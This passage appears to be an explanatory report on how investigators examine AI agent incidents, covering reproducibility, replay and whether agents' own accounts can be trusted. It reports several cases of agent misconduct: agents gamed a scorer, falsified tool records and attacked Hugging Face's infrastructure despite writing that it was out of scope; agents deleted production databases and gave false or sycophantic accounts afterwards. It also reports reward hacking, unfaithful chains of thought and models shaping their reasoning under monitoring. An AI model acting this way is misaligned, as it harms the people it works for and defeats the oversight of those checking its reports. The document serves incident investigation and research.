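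Readers can easily infer too much from a proof of this kind. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a standardised replay of a model's calculation, and warns that this is not evidence that an earlier run on ordinary software took place. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to cover calculations as commercial services perform them. Its proof would show that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine carried it out. *Sable* (2026) describes the fuller goal of showing that a reply follows from the prompt, the committed weights and a source of randomness that the server did not choose. Such a proof would also reveal whether the provider had manipulated the random choice of words.

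Methods that need less computation compare a reply with a trusted copy of the model. An exact match can't be expected, because tiny numerical differences can change a word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different outputs to 1,000 identical requests, even with random sampling turned off. DiFR's method allows for such differences and can distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with no added overhead for the provider. Investigators can also apply it afterwards to saved outputs, provided someone still has the model. Other replay methods compare the model's internal calculations. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), these show only that a text is consistent with the model, not that the model wrote it.

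*AViD Workshop 2026* lists auditors among those who would benefit, since they could confirm that the model in use is the one outsiders tested. The benefit for incident response is narrower. A proof connects a model's input to its output, so it would not reveal that a tool result in the input was false. It also would not have helped Hugging Face identify its intruder in July, because the agents sent commands to its servers, and an intruder has no reason to attach a proof of which model wrote them.

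### Records too large for people to read

Even a complete and genuine record is of little use if nobody can read it in time. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its roughly 17,000 recorded events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, which involved sending them large amounts of real attack code. Their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a responder from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. This seems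 sensible, since the first hours of a break-in are a bad time to choose one. Its disclosure does not say how often the analysis was wrong.

METR had far more to read. If the average transcript had held only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, the whole set would have come to nearly a billion words. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits, which customers use to pay for access to a model. Safety filters also interfered with this work until OpenAI supplied a version of Sol without them.

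The investigators ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or taking part in the attack. For each stretch of transcript, a Sol agent listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and wrote reports. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

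This process produced several errors that took some time to notice. An agent preparing a chart missed a large amount of data. Another agent described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records. Results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

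Sol also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's report did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it said the first report might have been too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

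Critics objected that METR used Sol to help investigate an attack in which Sol had taken part. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had since locked away. If AI models were colluding to deceive people, an investigation that relied on one of them could fail completely. METR accepts much of this. It did not notice Sol lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed, and it says that reading the transcripts might have made Sol more inclined to collude. It argues that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI.

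That defence justifies using AI but not relying so heavily on Sol. A deliberate cover-up seems unlikely, since Sol turned up a great deal of damaging evidence about other Sol agents. Leniency is a more realistic concern. It could distort the findings without any intent to deceive, and would affect some more than others. Anyone with access to the data can check a message count or a recovered file against the original entries, but a summary of why an agent joined the attack is much harder to check. One safeguard would have been to run another developer's downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers, give it a few dozen of the same transcripts, and have a person read the passages on which the two models disagreed.

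## Whether an agent's run can be reproduced

Engineers usually investigate a fault by reproducing it, but the furniture shop's agent might refund £48 on one rerun and £480 on the next. Whether these reruns count as reproducing the incident depends on what the shop wants to find out.

### Replay, re-execution and rate testing

Replay means stepping through a run with the model's recorded outputs, so the model generates nothing new. The shop's engineer would feed the stored replies back to the harness and watch it look up the order, ask for approval and send £480 to a dummy payment service. This shows what happened and how the code around the model handled it. Replay gives the same result every time, so it can't show whether the agent would make the mistake again.

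Re-execution means running the same agent again from the same starting state, with the model generating new outputs. If the agent refunds £480 a second time, the shop knows the first mistake was not a fluke. If it refunds the correct £48, the shop has learned very little, because an agent that gets this email wrong half the time still has a 50% chance of getting it right on a single rerun.

Rate testing means re-executing the run many times and counting how often the agent makes the mistake. It is the only one of these methods that can show whether a new instruction has made the mistake less common.

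### Random choice, rounding and other people's requests

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, z. A setting called temperature, T, controls how the software turns scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, "list" with a score of 2 and "delete" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "delete" 27% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 12% of the time, and at 0.2 less than 1%. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which in principle removes the randomness.

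In practice, rerunning an agent may not reproduce its original run, because the model's scores for possible next tokens can change. Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds their sum of 1,008 to 1,010.

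The order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the batch's size affects the order. When a request is alone, the software may split its sum between two processors, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch contains four requests, the processors are already busy, so each adds a whole row in order, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. In the example above, the same request would produce 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

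Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) made this explanation widely known. The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got the 80 different answers mentioned earlier. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

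The company then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the software that runs a model is deterministic if its input includes every user's requests, and that a single user sees variation only because the load changes. This is mostly right, but load isn't the only cause. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent one request at a time to a model on a common type of chip and still got different answers until they switched off one component of the standard software. In one run, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step the number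 format allows at that size, and this changed which token ranked first.

Differences this small can change what an agent does. When Qi and colleagues varied the other requests in the batch, the model produced a different tool call for two of 188 queries. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. These rates of 1% to 3% are for single questions, and an agent's run contains many, each dependent on earlier answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect the output, and that models which write long chains of thought are affected most, because an early rounding difference grows as they reason.

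If each step of a run had a 99.9% chance of repeating exactly, a run of 2,000 steps would repeat only about 13.5% of the time (0.999^2000). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared 60,000 runs by six agent systems and found that repeated attempts at a task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. The share of tasks that a system solved on a single attempt varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points between rounds, and it still varied at temperature zero.

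An investigator usually doesn't need an exact repeat of the run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it passes to them, and starts from the hypothesis that the arguments vary more. For the PocketOS deletion, the important part is the argument that specifies which volume to delete. A second run might call the same tools in the same order but delete a disposable staging volume. A third might take a different route and still reproduce the harm by deleting the production volume.

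### Servers that repeat themselves

Since 2025, researchers have greatly reduced how much a server slows down when its output must be repeatable. Xin and colleagues report that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, while the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Those modes also don't always produce repeatable output. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found that every deterministic configuration they tried on one small Google model still produced mismatches, for instance when the server split a long prompt differently. Their own server has a machine-checked proof and passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but it runs more slowly than the standard servers.

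Most commercial services don't offer repeatable answers. One reason, according to *LLM-42* (2026), is that with batch-invariant routines, a single request that needs a repeatable answer slows down every other request in its batch. In one test, this cut the server's output by 56%.

The best evidence on whether commercial models give customers repeatable outputs is a test from October 2026. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent the same 70 requests five times a day for two days to 14 commercial deployments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each request asked whether a document met a requirement. No deployment gave the same output every time for every request, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". The temperature could rarely be set to zero,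 because eight deployments rejected the setting and four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

Suzuki also ran an open model on a private server. With batch-invariant routines switched on, eight simultaneous senders got exactly the same outputs as a single sender. Without the routines, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict changed on five. The routines made the test take 18% longer. But the guarantee held only for one type of chip. On a different type, 30 of 650 verdicts changed even though the requests were identical.

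Deterministic serving has to be in place before an incident for investigators to reliably reproduce the agent's run. If the original server was not deterministic, switching to a deterministic one afterwards gives them a run they can repeat exactly, but it may not be the run that caused the harm. To recreate the original arithmetic, they would need to know which other requests were in the batch at every step. Deployers never see that information, and providers have little reason to store it.

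### Tools, data and models that change

An agent's surroundings change too, and the incident itself may have changed them. If the furniture shop runs its agent again on the live system, the order tool will show that the customer has already had a £480 refund, and the agent will probably refuse to pay another. PocketOS could not rerun its agent on the same volume after the agent had deleted it. Websites, prices and search results also change for reasons unrelated to the incident.

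To reproduce a run, investigators need a copy of the systems as they were when it began, or stand-ins that return the recorded results. Stand-ins work only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If it opens a file that it didn't open in the first run, there is no recorded result, and whoever built the test has to invent one. The copy should also be isolated, because accurately repeating a destructive run will cause the same damage.

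The model may also change, so a version record has to hold more than a product name. Suzuki notes that providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice, and that a model's behaviour has sometimes changed while its name stayed the same. One Google model in the test gave the same verdict on every request all day, then a different verdict on one or two requests the next day. A team that ran all its tests in one afternoon would have judged it stable.

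Moving an agent to a successor model changes the weights, and it can also change the default settings and how much earlier reasoning the model sees. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default thinking effort is "high" on Opus 5 and "medium" on Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also ties its stored reasoning to the model and conversation that produced it. If a customer continues the conversation on a model that can't read that reasoning, the service drops it and answers anyway. Unless investigators have turned on an optional notice, they could easily believe that the second model had seen the whole run. The service also checks for changes to the instructions, tools or messages that came before the reasoning. Editing one line of a transcript to see whether it mattered can fail that check, with or without an error message.

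### Testing a fix against a recording

Replay avoids nearly all of these problems because it uses recorded results instead of calling the model or outside services again, so the live model's output can vary. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out the requirements. The task, code and settings must stay fixed, and the code must behave the same way when it receives the same inputs. The record must include every model output, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay program must also check that each stored result matches the request it is about to answer. Some products advertised as "record and replay" do not attempt an exact replay. The system in *Get Experience from Practice* (2025), for example, records work so that agents can reuse it.

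*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that uses replay to test repairs. It records each model call, tool call and routing decision, so an engineer can replay most of the run while one part operates live with new code. In one of the paper's six sample incidents, an agent mistakes an amount in dollars for a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. The engineer adds a limit to the trading tool and replays the mistaken order to confirm that the new version blocks the sale the old one made. The test doesn't call the real model, so a company can repeat it whenever it changes its software.

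Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used simulated models. Their perfect score on six cases therefore shows that the method can work, but not how often it will. They also introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. No test built from the same recordings could have caught 110 of the other 141, because the recorded input either didn't reach the faulty code or didn't expose the fault. None of the missed faults let the original harmful action through. However, a recording tests a repair only against the mistake that was recorded, and the next agent may make a slightly different one.

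This method works for testing repairs to tools and permissions, but not to the agent's instructions. If the furniture shop adds the rule "refund only the damaged item" and replays the run, the stored model output will still contain the £480 refund request, because the model wrote it before the rule existed. To test the rule, the shop has to have the model generate new responses, more than once.

### How many runs are enough

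Suppose the shop adds the rule, runs the agent 50 times on similar emails and sees no mistakes. If the agent had made the mistake in 2% of runs before the change and the rule had no effect, the chance of 50 clean runs would still be 0.98^50, or 36%, so the shop could wrongly conclude that the rule had fixed the problem.

The number of clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate of p or more, with 95% confidence, is the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is no more than 0.05. Comparing two versions that both fail occasionally takes a different formula. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. The number of runs for each version is then approximately:

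n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For failure rates of 2% and 1%, that is 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300.

| What the shop wants to claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The agent fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29, all clean |
| The agent fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299, all clean |
| The agent fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995, all clean |
| The new version fails 1% of the time and the old one 2% | About 2,300 of each version |

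Small differences take many runs to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task coding test in which detecting an improvement of two percentage points took about nine full rounds of the test, and detecting one point took about 36 rounds, or 18,000 attempts.

If a run costs 50p, the shop can afford 2,995 of them, but a company whose agents work for days at a time can't afford that many. It can often manage with fewer by starting each run partway through. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) replays a recorded run up to a chosen step, lets the model continue from there many times, and reports how often the run ends badly and how uncertain that figure is. A coding agent might open a file containing a password in 1 run in 100 and misuse the password in 1 in 5 of those. The company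 would then need about 3,000 full runs to see six cases of misuse, but only about 30 that start just after the agent has read the file. The shorter test measures how often the agent misuses a password it has found, but not how often it finds one.

These calculations are valid only if the test runs are independent and resemble real work. Two thousand copies of the lamp email, all sent on a Tuesday, would provide little evidence of how the agent handles a torn sofa. The calculations also require a measurement of how often the old version makes the mistake. If the old agent completes 1,000 runs without repeating its mistake, another 1,000 clean runs after the change are no evidence that the change helped.

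When a company says it has fixed an agent, the first question is what it changed. If Railway applied a delay to every deletion request, a few test requests would show that the delay worked, because its servers treat a request the same way whoever sends it. If PocketOS reworded its rule against destructive commands, it would need to measure how often the agent still broke the rule. If such deletions had happened once in 10,000 tasks, it would take about 30,000 runs without one to show that they had become rarer. A company that reports only that it has updated the instructions and hasn't seen the problem since may have improved nothing. If it can't run that many tests, it would do better to remove the agent's permission to make such deletions.

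### "It cannot be reproduced, so its cause cannot be known"

A company whose agent has caused damage might find this argument attractive, since it turns a technical difficulty into an excuse. Spelled out, it needs three premises:

1. Nobody can reproduce the run.
2. The only way to test an explanation of an event is to reproduce the event.
3. Nobody can know the cause of an event if they can't test the explanation.

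A company usually can't re-execute a long run exactly, for the reasons above. But with a full record it can replay the run as often as it likes, and with access to the model it can often get the same kind of harmful action again, even if the wording and steps differ.

It is reasonable to require that an explanation be tested, at least if a test can be any evidence that could have contradicted it, but the test doesn't have to repeat the event. Accident investigators routinely explain events that happened once. They explained why the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 without launching another shuttle in freezing weather. They had photographs of smoke escaping from a joint in one of the booster rockets, recovered wreckage with a hole burned through it, and laboratory tests showing that the rubber seals in such joints lost resilience in the cold. Each of these findings could have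 been evidence for a different cause.

METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion in much the same way, working from messages and transcripts without running any of the agents again. ExploitGym required the agents to break into programs by a specified route and retrieve a "flag", text that proved they had succeeded. Its creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into by that route. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. This explanation fits what the agents did as well as what they wrote about their motives, since most of the activity on the board before the attack went into projects for fooling the scorer.

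Investigators of an agent incident have fewer established facts to reason from than accident investigators do. Engineers know a great deal about how rubber behaves in the cold, and one cold seal is much like another, but nobody has a comparable theory of why a model's weights make one tool call more likely than another. Sampling also limits what an investigator can explain. If an agent misuses a password in 1 run in 500, an investigator may be able to explain why the rate is 1 in 500 and not 1 in 5,000, but chance may be the only explanation for why it happened on a particular Friday. The company can still act on this partial explanation by removing the password or the permission.

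### When the test differs from the incident

Re-executing a run, unlike replaying it, gives the agent a chance to work out that it is in a test. One agent in Anthropic's old logs broke off its attack when it concluded that the company was real. An investigator who re-executed that run against a mock company might see the agent finish the attack, and would then overestimate the danger. An agent that suspects someone is watching might instead behave better than it did in the incident. The agents in the Hugging Face case planned much of their conduct around the scorer they imagined.

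Investigators can make the copy of the environment more realistic by using plausible names, files and dates. They can also search the chains of thought from the rerun for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are a good reason to discard a run, but their absence is weaker evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, because an agent can respond to a clue without mentioning it.

Investigators sometimes can't access the agent they need to test. METR could not send any requests to the locked-away research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR did have GPT-5.6 Sol, but testing it would show only how Sol behaves. METR can therefore describe what the agents did and offer a well-supported account of why, but it can't determine how often the research model would do the same again, or whether it would still have attacked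 Hugging Face if its tasks had been possible.

Investigators could not have restaged the attack with access to the model alone. An agent that joined on 11 July read a board where others had been posting for three days, and about 1,200 agents had used the board by the end of 13 July. Investigators could have given one agent a copy of the board as it stood at noon and watched what it did next, but to recreate the replies it would get, they would have needed to run hundreds of other agents at the same time, on a network sealed more tightly than the one the first group had escaped from. The transcripts also have gaps, so the exact starting point for some agents is lost.

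The single-agent test would still be worth doing. OpenAI kept the model's weights, so it could run tests designed by outside investigators and give them the transcripts without letting anyone else handle the model. A few hundred runs, some with possible tasks and some with impossible ones, would be enough to detect a large difference in how readily the agents join in. An ordinary deployer cannot run such tests once the provider retires the model, so it should measure how often the behavior recurs in the weeks after an incident, while the model that caused the damage is still available.

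## Whether the agent's own account can be believed

Investigators who can't rerun an agent can still ask it what happened. Crane asked the agent that had deleted his database, and the press reported its answer as a confession. But a model can write a fluent, apologetic explanation whether or not it is true. How far investigators can trust the explanation depends largely on when the agent wrote it and what it had read by then.

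### Three kinds of testimony

Prior reasoning is the chain of thought an agent writes before it acts. A later explanation is what it writes in the same conversation when someone asks about the act. An outside reading comes from a model instance that took no part in the run and only reads the transcript.

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts can influence the action. If that reasoning includes "this volume belongs to staging", those words are part of the model's input when it writes the deletion command. But the model might have written the same command without them, so the reasoning doesn't necessarily show what caused the command.

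An explanation the agent gives after the act can't have influenced it. The model has no memory of the act and can only reread the conversation. But when the same model reads the same text, it repeats nearly the same internal calculations, and it may be able to draw on some of them in its answer.

When asked how it did something, an agent often seems to give a textbook answer instead of describing what it did. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

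A fresh instance that reads the agent's record has no special knowledge of the agent's reasons, and it can misjudge what it reads. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models grade security analyses by other models. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and the correct answer. On one model's analyses, the jury gave the same grade as human reviewers 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched the human reviewers 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury marked only four of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

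| Testimony | What the model has read | What its words could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Prior reasoning | Everything in its input before the act | Facts, rules and plans it had put into words before acting |
| Later explanation | Also the act, its results and the question | Events recorded in the conversation, and perhaps the model's general tendencies |
| Outside reading | Whatever transcript the investigator supplies | What that transcript contains |

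Li and colleagues warn that when a developer shows only a summary of an agent's reasoning, the summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Investigators should therefore check whether they have the original text or a summary before they rely on the wording.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds software from a user's descriptions. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune reported the incident that month, largely from Lemkin's social media posts.

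When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when database queries came back empty, and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

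The agent made true and false statements with the same confidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. The false statement about the rollback was the most dangerous, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known its recovery options. Ignorance is enough to explain the false answer, since models often answer questions about tools they haven't tried.

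The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to assess. People often describe panicking when they explain a disastrous mistake, and a model trained on such accounts can easily produce the same explanation. Nothing in Fortune's report shows that the model was in any state resembling panic. But the agent also said that queries had come back empty before the deletion, which Replit could check in its logs. If they had, Replit could use rate testing from that point, with empty results in half the runs and normal results in the rest.

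Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system, and add a mode for planning with the agent without risking live code. Replit could make these changes without deciding whether the agent had panicked.

### The PocketOS "confession"

The PocketOS agent answered Crane in a similar tone. According to Live Science, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", and then gave a list of failures. Each listed failure is worth checking separately.

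| What the agent wrote | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| It ran a destructive action without being asked | The task in the transcript, and Railway's record of the request |
| It guessed instead of verifying | Whether the transcript shows it looking up the volume before the deletion |
| It did not understand what it was doing | Nothing directly, though the transcript may show what it had read about the command |
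| It violated every principle it was given | A comparison of the full list of rules with everything it did |

The first statement is well supported, because Crane says the task was something else and Railway confirms the deletion. The second can be partly checked, because a transcript shows whether an agent looked something up. The third describes a state of mind, which no log contains. The fourth may well be an exaggeration, and an investigator would need to see all the rules to check it.

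Crane's rules were probably in the model's input when he asked his question. The model could have produced most of the list by comparing those rules with the agent's actions, as Crane could have done himself. The list is therefore weak evidence that the rules played any part when the agent sent the deletion request. It would be much better evidence if the agent had written, before the deletion, that a rule forbade it.

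The apology may also have been an attempt to please Crane. Live Science notes that earlier studies found agents can be sycophantic, and taking all the blame is an easy way to please someone who has just lost a database. It can also mislead investigators, because the quoted statement doesn't mention that the token allowed more than Crane realised, or that Railway's older entry point lacked a delay.

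### Experiments with planted reasons

Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons for an answer, so they plant one and see whether the model mentions it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer key in the question's hidden data. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

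In another experiment, Anthropic trained models in settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

These models are now old. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that a hint test only works if the hint sways the model, which happens less often as models improve. They propose testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

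In one of their examples, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will judge a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

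If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 77%, for example, the score is 0.07 ÷ 0.30, or about 23%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, Mayne and colleagues found scores from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations raised accuracy on average.

The researchers also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

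Explanations may therefore provide some information about how a model tends to decide. But the experiment used short questions with two possible answers, and an agent's run may involve thousands of steps. Even if explanations help predict on average what a model will do in similar cases, its explanation of a single deletion can still be wrong.

### Introspection and trained confessions

A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be only slightly better than another model's. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Even if they do, most of the value of an explanation comes from things another model could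 have worked out.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's calculations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That is some evidence of introspection, but it is too unreliable for investigators to depend on the model's own account.

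OpenAI has tried training models to report their own misconduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request and then wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

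That figure covers all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it is not the share of misconduct that went unreported. A trained confession is mainly useful for finding out what an agent did. It could alert a company to a deleted file, but the company would still need to check the confession, and the model's reason for deleting the file would remain uncertain. There is no sign that the Replit and PocketOS statements came from this kind of training.

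### How far chains of thought can be relied on in late 2026

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, or fail to reflect the model's actual reasoning. The model may settle on an answer and then justify it. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, even though the words reflect little of that computation. It may also hide information in its choice of words. Each problem needs a different test, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports tests for all three.

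Chains of thought have become less dependable in recent models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty, and the gap mostly closes when the two models write at similar length. But in one set of health questions, OpenAI planted information that changed Astra's answers, and the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. Astra's final answers did mention the planted information more often than Sol's.

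Astra is also much better at controlling how its reasoning looks. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions about their chains of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told not to think about a history question, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

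This ability doesn't mean that Astra normally disguises its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that it can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it can probably write about a sunlit desk instead of its reasoning only when a question needs little written reasoning. But Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so investigators have less reasoning to read.

An agent's later explanations can also be false. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested Astra before release in a simulated research task, and it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In some cases it repeated the false claims to a person who asked follow-up questions, or didn't correct them. Astra falsified labels far less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100 runs, but asking Astra afterwards was still not a reliable way to find out whether it had.

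Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning remained readable and informative. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in more powerful models. An investigator should therefore look for results on the exact model involved, because a figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence about an agent running in late 2026.

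### "An agent's explanation is worthless as evidence"

The strict sceptic's argument has four steps:

1. A model writes an explanation because the words are likely to follow the text it has read.
2. Nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the act.
3. Experiments show that the two often differ.
4. A statement that often fails to match the facts is no evidence about them.

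The first three premises are broadly right, although training also shapes which words are likely, and OpenAI's confession research suggests that training can make honest statements more likely. The fourth is wrong, because a statement is evidence for a claim if the model is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. A model's statements can meet that standard and still be wrong quite often.

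An agent's admission can be strong evidence even when its silence is weak evidence. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and never otherwise. A mention then proves that it used the hint, but without one, an investigator who started with even odds should still think there is a 43% chance that it did (0.375 ÷ 0.875). Admissions are only strong evidence if false ones are rare, which is doubtful when a user has just accused the agent of something.

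The Hugging Face investigation is the best answer to sceptics of agents' own accounts, because the agents wrote their reasoning before they acted. METR found agents writing that what they were doing was unintended or out of scope. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

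These remarks count against the theory that the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. Once an agent had written that the attack was out of scope, those words were in the input for its next actions. METR also found no case in which agents concluded that the hacking was an intended part of the task.

There is some reason to think the agents were candid. They wrote openly about faking the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but METR saw little interest from them in faking their reasoning. One agent wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts. Investigators can't count on this candor from every model. OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought.

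The agents' stated motives are less certain. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifiers labeled 97 as showing an interest in the scorer and 89 as showing an interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not check these labels in detail. OpenAI also limited METR to publishing 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so outsiders have to judge much of the rest from paraphrases.

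The agent may have been influenced by "peers doing it", or it may have used that to justify something it would have done anyway. To find out, investigators would have to rerun the scenario without the other agents' messages and see whether it still attacked. The remark about scope doesn't have this problem, because it shows that the agent had put the limit into words, whatever its motive afterwards.

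### Comparison with human witnesses

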